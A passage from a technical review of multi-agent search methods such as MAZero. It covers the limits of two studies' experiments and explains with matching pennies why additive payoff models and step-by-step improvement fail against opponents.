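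Both studies ran each program only three times per map. They also gave MAZero seven samples per node. Liu and colleagues had used ten and found that MAZero played better with a larger search, so the comparison may understate its strength. Both studies tested the effect of removing components only in the matrix games, so the StarCraft results show that the complete programs learn faster, but not how much of the gain comes from the additive model or the mixed differences.

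### Why these methods do not carry over to opponents

An additive model of a zero-sum game's payoff adds one term for the row player's action to one for the column player's. Under this model, each player has a best action whatever the other does, so neither needs to guess or randomise. Players do need to randomise in matching pennies, where the mixed difference is 2, but an additive model fitted to all four cells just rates heads and tails equally.

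Step-by-step improvement also breaks down when players have opposing goals. In a team, every accepted change raises the same payoff, so the search must eventually reach a joint action that no allowed change improves. In matching pennies, no joint action is stable. If both coins show heads, the column player gains by switching to tails, and the row player then gains by doing the same. The column player then switches back to heads and the row player follows, which returns both coins to heads.

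MAZero's optimistic scoring relies on the team choosing the best continuation. When an opponent can also affect the continuation, the top quarter of the results comes from positions that the opponent will try to avoid. Sampling the opponent's actions may also leave the best reply off the shortlist, as described in the previous section.

A program could still use these methods to search for a team's best reply to a fixed mixed strategy of the opponent. DORA's search for Diplomacy orders is similar, since it changes the orders of neighbouring units in an action that already works. The team's mixed strategy is harder to split between agents. Suppose two units must attack the same side, left or right, and succeed only if the enemy is guarding the other side. If the units share one coin toss, they succeed half the time whichever side the enemy guards. If each tosses its own coin, they choose the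 same side only half the time and succeed a quarter of the time. No other pair of separate probabilities guarantees more. The program therefore has to assign probabilities to joint actions of the whole team, as the Diplomacy programs do with their shortlists.
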